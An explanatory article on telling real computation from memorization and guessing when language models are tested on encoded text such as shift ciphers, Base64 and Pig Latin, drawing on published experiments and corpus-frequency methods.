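# How to tell computation from memorization when testing language models with encoded text

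## Encoded text as a test, and how a model can pass without decoding

Evaluators use encoded-text tests to find out what a language model can work out for itself. They take an ordinary word or sentence (the plaintext), rewrite it by a fixed rule, and ask the model to recover the original. The rule may be a common one like Base64 or a cipher simple enough to work out by hand. Other tests give the model plaintext and ask for the encoded string, or ask a question in encoded form and want only the answer. An encoding here means any fixed, reversible rule that turns plaintext into another string, so ciphers count as encodings too.

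A model might answer correctly without applying the rule to the whole text. Its training data might have included a web page with that exact string and its solution, or it might have decoded half the sentence and guessed the rest from context.

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text from all the tokens before it. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding each new token to the text it predicts from. Tokens are the units in which it reads and writes, and they are often several characters long. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". The model learns to predict from its training corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the internet (*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, 2026). Many models also write a chain of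 thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) showed their models a worked example that decodes "fgnl" into "stay" one letter per line: f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y.

### Three encodings by hand

Base64 lets computers send any kind of data through channels that accept only plain characters. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard. A computer stores each letter of ordinary English text as one byte, which is eight binary digits (bits). Base64 splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits. Each group represents a number from 0 to 63, and the standard assigns a character to each number: capital letters for 0 to 25, lowercase letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, + for 62 and / for 63.

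For the word "cat" the steps are these:

1. The letters c, a and t have the byte values 99, 97 and 116, which in binary are 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100.
2. End to end they make 011000110110000101110100.
3. Cut into sixes, that gives 011000, 110110, 000101 and 110100, or 24, 54, 5 and 52.
4. The characters with those numbers are Y, 2, F and 0, so "cat" becomes Y2F0.

If one or two bytes are left over at the end, the encoder fills out the last group with zeros and adds equals signs to make the output a multiple of four characters long, which is why so many Base64 strings end in "=". Decoding reverses these steps.

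The six-bit groups straddle the boundaries between letters. The a in "cat" contributes four bits to the 2 and four to the F, so no output character encodes it alone. The encoding of a string therefore depends on its position in the text. For example, "scat" becomes c2NhdA==, which does not contain Y2F0, but "bobcat" becomes Ym9iY2F0, which does, because "cat" starts a new group of three letters.

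A shift cipher, which is simpler, moves every letter k places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from z to a. It is usually called rot-k, for "rotate". If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, encoding sends letter x to (x + k) mod 26, and decoding subtracts k. Rot-13 turns "cat" into "png", and rot-3, which Julius Caesar used, turns it into "fdw". The number k is the key, the part of an encoding that an evaluator can vary without changing the procedure, and there are 25 keys that change the text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains that rot-13 is the most common shift online because people in forums use it to hide hints and spoilers.

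Pig Latin, a children's language game, moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay", so "cat" becomes "atcay". Players disagree about words that begin with a vowel ("in" may become "inay", "inway" or "inyay"), and the choice of syllable serves as a key. The encoding is also slightly ambiguous. "Ogsfray" could decode to "frogs" or "sfrog", and choosing between them requires knowing English.

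### Why evaluators like such tasks

Marking is easy and needs no subjective judgment because, apart from oddities like "sfrog", each question has only one correct answer. Standard software produces the questions and the answer key together. For example, GNU's command-line tool *basenc* converts any file to and from Base64 and several related encodings.

The supply of questions is also practically unlimited. There are about eight billion strings of seven letters (26 to the seventh power), each with 25 shifted versions, and no web page lists more than a tiny fraction of them. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, built a test on shift ciphers largely for this reason. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training corpus, and it eventually affects most published tests. The usual remedy is to write new questions, but this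 takes labour, and the new set may not be as hard as the old one. A new cipher item takes no labour to produce and tests the same skill as the previous one.

That last property holds because the decoding rule doesn't depend on content. Moving each letter back n places decodes a message with shift n, and as McCoy and colleagues point out, this works equally well for any n and any words. A person who deciphered one rot-13 message could presumably decipher a rot-12 message about something else. If a model's accuracy depends on the message's topic or the shift, something other than the rule influenced its answers.

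Prabhakar and colleagues also chose shift ciphers because they let an evaluator separate difficulty from familiarity. No shift takes more counting than thirteen, yet thirteen is the shift with the most examples on the internet. In most other tasks, the familiar cases are also the easy ones, so an evaluator cannot tell whether familiarity or ease helped the model. Each letter is also a separate problem, so a wrong answer can be traced to the exact letters where decoding failed.

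An endless supply of strings guards against a model having seen a particular test item, but the model can still rely on memory if it has seen the task. Musawi and Lu themselves attribute the better scores they found at shift 3 to that shift's popularity on the web.

### Four ways to be right without a general procedure

The simplest way for a model to pass without decoding is to recall a whole pair of plain and encoded text. "Hello World" is a common programming example, and its Base64 form, SGVsbG8gV29ybGQ=, is widely published. HashiCorp's documentation page *base64decode Function* prints the two together. A model trained on a few such pages could return the right answer even if it had not learned how Base64 encodes text in six-bit groups. *Base64Bench*, which tests both encoding and decoding, lists "Hello World" among its simple, memorizable items. A slightly changed text can reveal this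 kind of recall. "Hello Worms" is SGVsbG8gV29ybXM=, which differs only in the two characters before the equals sign, and a model relying on the stored pair alone would probably still decode it as "Hello World".

Some pairs of plain and enciphered words also recur, because writers tend to demonstrate ciphers with common words. McCoy and colleagues therefore expect the enciphered form of "time" to appear more often in a model's training data than that of "emit", although the two words have the same letters and take the same work to decode.

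A model can also recall encoded text in pieces. Base64 encodes text in blocks of three bytes, so texts that start with the same phrase also start with nearly the same encoded characters. Josefsson lists "foo" as Zm9v and "foobar" as Zm9vYmFy, which begins with the same four characters. Any message that opens with "What is " opens, in Base64, with V2hhdCBpcy. Records in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, generally start with a brace, a quotation mark and a letter, and any record that does begins with eyJ in Base64. A model that has learned a few thousand such fragments can assemble the encoding of a text that nobody has encoded before.

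A model may also have a real procedure that works for only one variant of the task. Rot-13 can be decoded with thirteen letter swaps, a with n, b with o, and so on to m with z. A model that knows these swaps can decode any rot-13 text, including nonsense, so testing it on new rot-13 text won't reveal the limitation. But the swaps don't involve counting through the alphabet, so they don't help with rot-12. Something like this would explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded rot-13 far better than rot-2 when McCoy and colleagues tested them in 2023.

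Training should arguably lead to something better than this. Hartmann (2024), in *LLMs Understand Base64*, observes that the web holds a great deal of Base64, and that a model trained to predict it can either memorize every instance or learn the rule. The rule takes far less space to store, so training should favour it. This argument is persuasive up to a point, and it makes it likely that capable models have more than a stock of memorized pairs. But it implies only that training favours the simplest rule that fits the examples. If nearly all the ciphered text in a corpus is rot-13, swapping thirteen pairs of letters fits it very well, and a model gains little by learning to count through the alphabet.

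The remaining route is to guess. A model that decodes part of a message can complete it with whatever text is likely, and since test messages are mostly ordinary English, the likely completion is often the true one. McCoy and colleagues put the matter in terms of Bayes' rule. The model has to find the output with the highest probability given the input, and

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

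The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate plaintext fits the encoded string. The second is the output probability, that is, how likely the candidate is as a piece of text, whatever the question. For an exact decoder the second factor never matters, because only one candidate fits and all the others score zero. A model with a blurred grasp of the cipher will find that several candidates fit tolerably well, and then the commoner text has the advantage. (The formula describes the problem the model faces; McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models literally carry out this multiplication.)

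Suppose a model has decoded the first three letters of a word as s, t and a, and gives the fourth a 60% chance of being z and a 40% chance of being y. Suppose also that "stay" is 1,000 times more common in English than "staz". The cipher evidence favours "staz" by 1.5 to 1, but word frequency favours "stay" by 1,000 to 1, so the model will answer "stay". If the plaintext was "stay", the evaluator records a success even though the decoding favoured the wrong letter. If it was "staz", the model's knowledge of English has turned a correct decoding into a wrong answer.

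When a model decodes poorly enough, it writes plausible English instead of the original sentence. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in rot-12, and received "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is fluent but wrong, although its first four words have the same lengths as the original's and the comma is in the right place. A shift cipher leaves spaces and punctuation unchanged, so a model can infer something about the sentence from them without decoding the letters.

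Encoded questions leave still more room for guessing. Hartmann reports that chatbots correctly answered "What is the capital of Finland?" when it was encoded in Base64, but a model that decoded only "capital" and "Finland" would also have answered Helsinki. Asking for the exact plaintext is a stricter test than asking for a sensible reply.

### What counts as computation

Computation, unlike all of these, means a procedure that stays accurate when the string, the key or the content changes. Changing the string means using a new plaintext of the same kind, such as another English sentence. Changing the key keeps the procedure but alters its setting, for example from a shift of 13 to a shift of 8. Changing the content means using a different kind of text, such as rare names or strings of random letters instead of everyday sentences.

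The definition concerns the model's behaviour and leaves open how the model works inside, because all decoding relies partly on memory. Even people decoding by hand know the order of the alphabet from memory. Likewise, a model that had memorized the Base64 form of all 17,576 three-letter lowercase blocks could correctly decode any unspaced lowercase text. This should count as decoding, at least for Base64 with its standard character table. It differs from the patchy stock of fragments described above in its coverage, which an evaluator can measure.

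A model can be computing even if its accuracy is imperfect and varies with the shift. People who count along the alphabet make mistakes, and they make more of them on long counts. Prabhakar and colleagues call the corresponding behaviour in models noisy reasoning, in which the model follows the rule but each small operation has some chance of going wrong. For a shift of k, they count the work for each letter as the smaller of k and 26 − k steps, since a decoder can undo a shift of 25 by going one place forward. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, a seven-letter word comes out right with probability (1 − e) raised to the power 7 × min(k, 26 − k). With e at 1%, that is 93% for a shift of 1, 43% for 12, 40% for 13 and 93% for 25. Accuracy falls smoothly as the number of steps rises, and it is almost the same for shifts of 12 and 13, so a model that does very well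 at 13 and very badly at 12 needs some other explanation.

The right explanation is often a mixture. Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, decode words with a chain of thought, then compared the letters in the chain with the final answer. For 55 of 100 common words in rot-13, the chain contained an error but the final answer was correct. In rot-4 there were 34 such cases. The chain alone cannot have produced those answers. Some must have come from guessing, which turns a near miss into the nearest real word, but guessing should help about equally under either shift. When the plaintexts were improbable letter strings, which are hard to guess, there were 19 such cases in rot-13 and 1 in rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for rot-13 the model had two paths to the answer, one through its written steps and one directly from the coded word, and weighed them against each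 other. For rot-4 it may have had only the written steps.

A model can also mix recall and computation within a single string. *Base64Bench* began with an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote out the Base64 form of a long data record without running any code. The model got the ordinary field names right and made most of its mistakes in one field, a long random-looking key, as we would expect if it were recalling common fragments. But it also got a stretch of nineteen characters within the key right, which recall of common fragments can hardly explain. *Base64Bench* treats the case as only suggestive, because the model might have reproduced the key itself from its training data.

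It is therefore usually more useful to ask how much each route contributes to a model's accuracy, and no single change to a test will answer that. New sentences rule out recall of whole pairs, but a model that has memorized the thirteen swaps will still pass, and a good guesser may too. Random letters prevent guessing from context, but the swaps still work. A new key makes the memorized swaps useless, but if the messages are still everyday English, a model can pass by guessing from a rough decoding. The table shows what to expect when a model uses each route alone.

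| How the model gets its answers | New string, same key and kind of text | New key | New kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of whole pairs | Fails, unless the new pair is also well known | Fails, unless that pair is also well known | Fails on anything seldom printed with its encoding |
| Recall of fragments | Right in the stock parts, wrong between them | Mostly fails, since the fragments change | Falls as stock fragments become rare |
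| Procedure for one familiar variant | Holds | Drops sharply, even where the work is no greater | Holds |
| Guessing from a partial decoding | Often right if the text is ordinary | Depends on how much the model can still decode; errors are fluent | Falls on unlikely text; errors are more ordinary than the truth |
| Computation | Holds | Holds, apart from slips that increase with the work | Holds |

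## Comparing common and rare encodings of equal difficulty

A model may have only a procedure for one familiar variant, such as the letter swaps of rot-13. An evaluator can check for this by testing it on two encodings that take the same work but differ in task frequency, which is how often examples of them appear in the training corpus. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both. If it does much better on the common one, its success there depends partly on repeated exposure to that encoding in training.

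### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first estimates how common each candidate encoding is, usually by searching a large public collection of web text, since few developers release their training corpora. The evaluator then chooses a common and a rare encoding that need the same operations. Base64 and Base32 would make a poor pair because Base32 splits the bits into groups of five instead of six, so the arithmetic differs as well as the frequency. Two alphabet shifts make a better pair because their operations differ only in how many places each letter moves.

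In 2023, McCoy and colleagues compared rot-13 mainly with rot-2. Rot-2 takes less counting, so if a model does better on rot-13, the amount of counting can't be the reason. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), instead uses rot-12, which takes almost exactly as much counting as rot-13. Rot-2 and rot-12 are both rare. In C4, a public corpus of web pages, rot-13 is about 60 times more common than rot-2 and over 100 times more common than rot-12.

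Even rot-12 is not a perfect match for rot-13. Shifting a letter 13 places forward or back gives the same result, so a model that decodes a rot-13 message in the wrong direction still gets it right. With rot-12, the same mistake turns "stay" into "qryw", in which every letter is two places too early in the alphabet. Anyone who finds a gap between these two shifts should check the wrong answers for this pattern before attributing the gap to frequency.

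The plaintexts, the wording of the prompt and any worked example stay the same for both encodings. Asking the model to decode gives a cleaner comparison than asking it to encode, because the correct answer is the same sentence in both conditions and so is equally likely as text. When the model has to encode, the two correct answers are different strings, and one may look more like ordinary text.

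Arithmetic raises the same difficulty, because two functions given the same inputs produce different outputs. McCoy and colleagues compared (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and so appears often in web text, with (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. They ran the test once with matched inputs and once with matched outputs. GPT-4 scored 0.33 on the common function and 0.00 on the rare one with matched inputs, and 0.44 and 0.00 with matched outputs.

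The prompt need not be the one that produces the model's best performance, as long as it is the same for both encodings. McCoy and colleagues mostly just asked for the answer, because they were claiming only that one task is harder than another for a language model, not that either is impossible. A low score on the rare encoding under such a prompt is therefore little evidence of how well the model could do if it were allowed to write out intermediate steps.

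### The experiments of 2023

In the main experiment, McCoy and colleagues enciphered 100 sentences from GlobalVoices, an online news service, with each of the 25 shifts and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Each prompt named the shift and included one example sentence with its enciphered form. GPT-3.5 got 21% of the sentences right in rot-13 and none in any other shift. GPT-4 scored 0.82 on rot-1, 0.76 on rot-3 and at least 0.50 on rot-13, the three most common shifts in C4. It scored below 0.03 on each of the other 22. For example, it decoded the rot-8 form of "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent."

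The score on rot-2 was 0.02, which is hard to explain by any kind of counting. If GPT-4 had counted along the alphabet with the same small chance of a slip at each step, its rot-3 score of 0.76 would imply a rot-2 score of about 0.83 (0.76^(2/3)), and its rot-1 score of 0.82 would imply about 0.67 (0.82²). So GPT-4 did not decode rot-1 and rot-3 with a general counting procedure that works for any shift. Prompts that asked for intermediate steps raised its decoding accuracy substantially, but accuracy still peaked at rot-13, and rot-1 and rot-3 still scored higher than rot-2.

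McCoy and colleagues made similar comparisons on other tasks, including some that don't involve ciphers. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the main pairs.

| Task | Commoner variant | Rarer variant | Ratio of counts in C4 | Accuracy, commoner | Accuracy, rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Rot-13 | Rot-2 | About 60 to 1 | At least 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Encoding with moved consonants | Pig Latin | Boar Etruscan (invented) | No known uses of the rarer | 0.39 | 0.13 |
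| Joining letters from a list of words | First letters | Second letters | Not counted | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | About 150 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Sorting numbers | Descending | Ascending | About 1.5 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Boar Etruscan is Pig Latin with "uv" in place of "ay", so "cat" becomes "atcuv". McCoy and colleagues invented it, so it is certainly the rarer variant. Some of the drop from 0.39 to 0.13 may come from the answers, since words ending in "uv" are improbable text whatever the task. The decoding results avoid this problem because the answers are in plain English for both variants. GPT-4 still decoded Pig Latin significantly better, while GPT-3.5's advantage fell just short of significance.

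Pig Latin allows a finer comparison because its varieties add different syllables to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another public corpus, McCoy and colleagues found 68 cases of the "way" variety, 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". They added a fifth variety, "say", which had none. GPT-4's accuracy at encoding roughly followed these counts, from 0.42 for the most common variety to 0.23 for a rare one. Its mistakes also fit this pattern. When asked for the "yay" variety, GPT-4 wrote "inay", "ofay" and "artay", which belong to the more common "ay" variety. It then wrongly added "yay" to "should", which begins with a consonant.

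In decoding, the choice of syllable made no significant difference to either model. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. Decoding is the cleaner test, but it is worth testing encoding too, because an evaluator who tested only decoding would have missed the effect.

The number-sorting pair is evidence that reverse alphabetical order is not inherently harder than alphabetical order. Reversing the order of a list of numbers is the same kind of change, but "in ascending order" and "in descending order" are about equally common phrases, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both. The control is imperfect because numbers are not words, and because people often sort upwards without saying so, so the phrase count understates how common ascending order is. With about 100 lists in each condition, the two-point difference has a margin of error of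 roughly eleven points, so the result rules out a large effect of direction but not a modest one.

Later models show the same pattern, though less starkly. The 2024 version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Every model except Gemini 1.0 did best at a shift of 13, but Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts. Musawi and Lu tested ordinary English text at a shift of 12 and found that GPT-4o got 36% of items exactly right in the best of three set-ups, while four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families got none. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did about equally well on common and rare variants until they made the items harder. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found across 28 ciphers that models' ability with a cipher correlated with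 how common the cipher is in pretraining data.

### Counting encodings in web text

All these comparisons depend on counting encoded text, which is hard because the text is seldom labeled. McCoy and colleagues first tried searching C4 for the enciphered forms of common words, but this failed because many of those forms have other meanings. For example, "stop" shifted by 25 places is "rsno", which appears in C4 as an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

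They then searched for phrases people use when discussing shift ciphers, such as "Caesar cipher", "rot13" and "the next letter in the alphabet", and checked the results by hand. They discarded pages about a gene named ROT2 and about rot-5, a scheme that encodes digits. They counted each document once, whether or not it contained enciphered text.

The resulting figure measures how often people mention a cipher, but a model learns mostly from seeing it used. A forum post may hide a spoiler in rot-13 and never print the solution, while a tutorial on Caesar's cipher is likely to show the plain and enciphered text side by side. A hundred such tutorials might teach a model more than a thousand such posts.

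One result does not fit the counts. GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training corpus contained a different mix of forums and explanatory pages from C4's. Smaller shifts may also lead to fewer errors once a model can handle them at all. Without access to the corpus, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

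Small counts also add noise. C4 yielded 32, 22, 12 and 9 cases of the four attested varieties of Pig Latin, and the Pile yielded 68, 46, 26 and 8. The varieties fall in the same order in both corpora, but "way" is 8.5 times as common as "hay" in the Pile and only 3.6 times as common in C4. Counts this small can support a ranking, or a contrast as large as 60 to 1, but not a precise ratio.

Searching has become much easier. Infini-gram is a search engine that counts any sequence of tokens in a large corpus, and *Infini-gram* (2024) reports an average of under 20 milliseconds per count on a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. Its public service covers C4, the Pile and several newer collections. It can also count pages where two phrases occur near each other, such as "Caesar cipher" and "shift of 7", and return the documents. Someone still needs to read them, because a match may have nothing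 to do with ciphers. ROT2, for example, is also the name of a gene.

The infini-gram engine finds only matches that line up with token boundaries. According to its *API Endpoint* page, a search for "a" counts only the token that consists of a space and an a, not every letter a. A fragment of Base64 may divide into tokens differently depending on the characters around it, so a search for the fragment can miss many of its occurrences. Capital letters and leading spaces also change the results. To deal with this, *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the engine for medical terms, searched for several written forms in each query, up to the limit of four, and added up the counts when a term had more. For a cipher, the forms would include "rot13", "ROT13", "rot-13" and "ROT-13".

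Infini-gram mini is the better tool for searching for encoded text itself, because it works on characters. According to its *API Endpoint* page, a query may end at any character, and capitals matter, as they do in Base64. Its indexes include the monthly snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made between January and July 2025. Searches take seconds instead of milliseconds, and it can't search for two phrases together, so the two engines complement each other.

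Evaluators can avoid the proxy problem by testing a model whose training corpus is public. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) did this for arithmetic with GPT-J-6B, a model trained on the Pile. In some settings, the model was over 70 percentage points more accurate at multiplying the most frequent tenth of numbers than the least frequent tenth. Infini-gram now indexes the 4.6 trillion training tokens of the OLMo 2 models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that traces a model's outputs back to matching passages in its training data. But open models may be too weak for the test, since a model that fails on both encodings cannot show a gap between them. McCoy and colleagues tried an earlier OLMo model for their 2024 version, and it scored 0% on most tasks.

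Some training material never appears on the web. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published over 100 programs that generate virtually unlimited problems of this kind. One produces Caesar ciphers, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the tasks selected for training.

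Training on generated examples like this makes web counts a worse guide to how often a model has seen each shift. If a generator picks shifts at random, a model gets as much practice on rot-12 as on rot-13, and the performance gap between them may close. Even then, the model might have learned 25 separate sets of letter swaps rather than how to count through the alphabet, and no test limited to those 25 shifts would show the difference.

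### Practice or memorized strings

A model that does better on the common encoding may still be able to decode strings it has never seen. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the rot-13 test sentences exactly. The sentences came from news articles, and it is very unlikely that many of them had ever appeared online in rot-13, so GPT-4 almost certainly did not rely only on memorized strings.

The gap might show only that practice helps, as it does in people. *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity...* describes how practice makes slow, deliberate performance fast and automatic on many simple tasks. One of them is alphabet arithmetic, in which people count forward from a letter (C plus 4 is G), much as in a shift cipher. Someone who is quicker at a practised sum can still add. McCoy and colleagues accept the parallel and cite studies in which people did better on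 a task they had trained on than on a similar new one. They expect people to show much smaller gaps than GPT-4 did, because people can apply one abstract rule to every shift, but they did not test anyone.

It is also unclear what practice changes, even in people. Most psychologists have long held that adults recall the answers to small sums like 3 + 2 from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, defend the rival view that adults may still count, only very fast. Decades of experiments on single-digit addition have not settled this question for people, so a difference in accuracy between two ciphers is unlikely to settle it for a language model.

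Some direct evidence suggests that models learn procedures from examples. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, each answer depended on a mostly different set of documents. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type, and the most influential often demonstrated a method in formulas or code. If models learn encodings the same way, a common encoding would have an advantage because the corpus contains more demonstrations of how to use it. The study tested arithmetic-like tasks and examined only 2.5 billion tokens of training text, so applying its result to ciphers is a reasonable guess.

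The temperature function provides a closer test. McCoy and colleagues restricted the inputs to numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8% of the Celsius and Fahrenheit pairs in a sample of C4. Both models still did much better when the prompt described the task as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit than when it gave only the formula. Adding an uninformative sentence to the prompt also helped, but less. McCoy and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the models had learned the function and found it more easily under its usual name, but say they cannot rule out that the models had memorized even these unusual pairs. Evaluators could make the same comparison with ciphers by asking for "rot-13" in one condition and "move each letter back 13 places" in another.

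How far accuracy falls on rare encodings is more informative than whether it falls. A model with a general rule and extra practice at rot-13 should do best on rot-13 and somewhat worse, but still competently, on other shifts. Claude 3's success on some rare shifts partly fits this pattern. GPT-4's 2023 results do not, because practice at applying a general rule to rot-1 and rot-3 would have carried over to rot-2. GPT-4 had most likely learned separate procedures for a few popular shifts, each of which worked on new sentences but failed when the shift changed by one. Comparing only rot-13 with rot-12 could not have shown this. Testing all 25 shifts is easy, since a short program can produce every item, and the most useful results to examine are those for the rare shifts on either side of a common one.

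## Choosing the plaintext: likely sentences, nonsense and random strings

Testing every shift shows which procedures a model has, but a model with a poor procedure can still score well if the plaintext is easy to guess. Ordinary sentences are much easier to guess than random strings, which offer almost no clues. An evaluator can also choose sentences that lead a guessing model to one particular wrong answer.

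### How certain the decoding has to be

A model that is unsure of some letters leans towards likely text, as in the earlier example of "stay" and "staz". Bayes' rule, written for two candidate plaintexts A and B, gives a sense of how good the decoding must be to overcome this:

P(A | input) / P(B | input) = [P(input | A) / P(input | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first ratio on the right is the evidence from decoding, and the second is how much more likely A is than B as a piece of text. As McCoy and colleagues point out, a neural network rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, so the first ratio is finite in practice and a large enough second ratio can outweigh it.

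A model tends to replace the plaintext with likelier text when the two differ by only a letter or so. Suppose the model's reading of each letter favours the right letter over any particular wrong one by 99 to 1, and the plaintext ends with "a bridge of their owl", where the context makes "own" 1,000 times likelier than "owl". The two words differ in one letter, so the decoding favours "owl" by only 99 to 1, and the model writes "own". If the likelier word differed in two letters, the decoding would favour the right word by 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, and the model would write the right word.

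When the plaintext is "own", both ratios favour it and the model almost never gets it wrong. So a decoder that is slightly uncertain about every letter can look flawless on ordinary sentences.

### Three matched sets of sentences

To measure the effect, McCoy and colleagues built three sets of 100 sentences. The first came from GlobalVoices, the news service they also used to compare shifts. For the second, they used RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, to replace some of the words with others that were grammatical but improbable in context. For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence took these forms:

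- Likely: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Less likely: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Unlikely: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Each replacement has the same number of letters and tokens as the original word ("they" and "dogs", "building" and "climbing"), so all three versions take the same amount of decoding and writing. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2 to confirm that the plaintexts differed in probability across the sets, while their enciphered forms were about equally improbable. Without that check, differences between the encoded strings might have explained a difference in accuracy.

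In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences exactly, but only 13% of the unlikely, scrambled ones. This scoring counts a sentence as wrong if any word is wrong, so the drop in accuracy per word is smaller. If each sentence has ten words and errors are independent, GPT-4 decoded about 93% of the words in the likely sentences and about 82% in the scrambled ones.

GPT-4 could also still guess some letters from the rest of the word. A model that has read five letters of "jungle" can supply the sixth, whatever sentence the word is in. GPT-4's accuracy without any guessing may therefore have been below 13%.

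Some of the fall may have nothing to do with decoding. McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reverse lists of words, a task that involves no cipher. It scored 97% when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. They also cite earlier work in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it. An evaluator can check for this by having the model copy the same plaintexts unencoded. If the model writes "own" for "owl" in that test, the error does not come from decoding.

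The likelihood of the plaintext matters less when the model encodes than when it decodes, because the right answer then looks like gibberish however likely the plaintext was. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the likely sentences into rot-13 and 11% of the unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. McCoy and colleagues had expected this asymmetry. A likely output helps whenever the model is uncertain, but a familiar input helps only if the model has learned something about that particular input in training. Testers can therefore detect guesswork better with decoding tasks and limit it better with encoding tasks.

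Training models to reason at length reduced the effect but did not remove it, at least in 2024. McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely, and that it tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones. The model also did better in rot-13 than in rot-12 on the less likely sentences, which were harder to decode. A test with only news sentences would have hidden this gap between the ciphers, because both scores would have been close to 100%.

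### Sentences with one changed word

Tests with shuffled sentences show that likelihood matters, but researchers can't use them to predict what the model will write instead of the correct answer. McCoy and colleagues therefore made another set by replacing one word in each news sentence with a word that was grammatical but implausible. The new word differed from the original by at most two single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions. If a model relies partly on likelihood, it should tend to restore the original word.

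Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replaced an unlikely word with a likelier one more often than they gave the correct answer. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", although the rot-13 forms, "bjy" and "bja", differ in their last letter. It also changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about the need to collaborate with them, and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility".

Sentences containing unlikely phrases such as "beige responsibility" are a harsher test than random strings. Knowledge of English doesn't help a model decode a random string, but it does little harm, because no particular wrong answer is much more likely than the right one. With "beige responsibility", that knowledge pulls the model away from the correct answer, so a score on such sentences understates how well the model decodes. These sentences are useful because each has a predicted mistake, and a model that keeps making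 it is very probably using context to fill in or overrule its decoding.

The less a model can decode, the more its answers depend on which text is likely rather than on the ciphertext. GPT-4's answers in rot-13 averaged 3.4 edits from the correct sentence, while those in rot-10 averaged 68.4. Some of the rot-10 answers were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. In rot-2, some answers contained words related to the subject of the instructions. A sentence beginning "This decision was influenced by" came out as "This decryption was engineered by". Because the prompt partly determines which text is likely, evaluators should avoid plaintexts about codes or computers, which a model could guess just because the prompt mentions a cipher.

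### How much the structure of a text gives away

A good guesser can succeed with very little decoding. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in English passages with invented ones, such as "dwushed" and "zawk". They kept the word order, common words like "the" and "of", and endings such as -ing and -ed. No rule connected the invented words to the originals, so decoding could not recover them.

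Models still recovered much of the sense. One passage came from a sports story that appeared on the day of the test, too late to be in any training corpus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly read "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards", but it replaced the Steelers with the Giants and the Dolphins with the Eagles. In a passage about American law, it correctly restored the point that federal law overrides state law, but wrote about cigarette labels where the original had hearing aids.

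A little more information can make a model's reconstruction much more accurate. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave OpenAI's o3 a disguised post about whether a Dutch breakfast meat is safe to eat raw, it got the general situation right but many details wrong. They then restored one word, "Netherlands", and o3's version came close to the original, except that it mistook the pork for beef.

A model that can decode only the short, common words of a cipher text, plus a few endings, may guess the rest and produce a fluent sentence with the right general meaning, which a lenient marker might accept. Names and other specifics can't be inferred from sentence structure, so they are worth scoring separately. A shift cipher leaves digits unchanged, and "88" and "884" helped point Gemini to football, so it is safer to leave digits out of the plaintext.

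Invented words are also useful as plaintext. "Zawk" sounds like an English word but has no meaning. A model that decodes such words well but random letters badly is probably relying on the usual letter patterns of English. Prabhakar and colleagues used a finer scale for their chain-of-thought experiments, sorting single words into groups by probability.

### Random strings and *Base64Bench*

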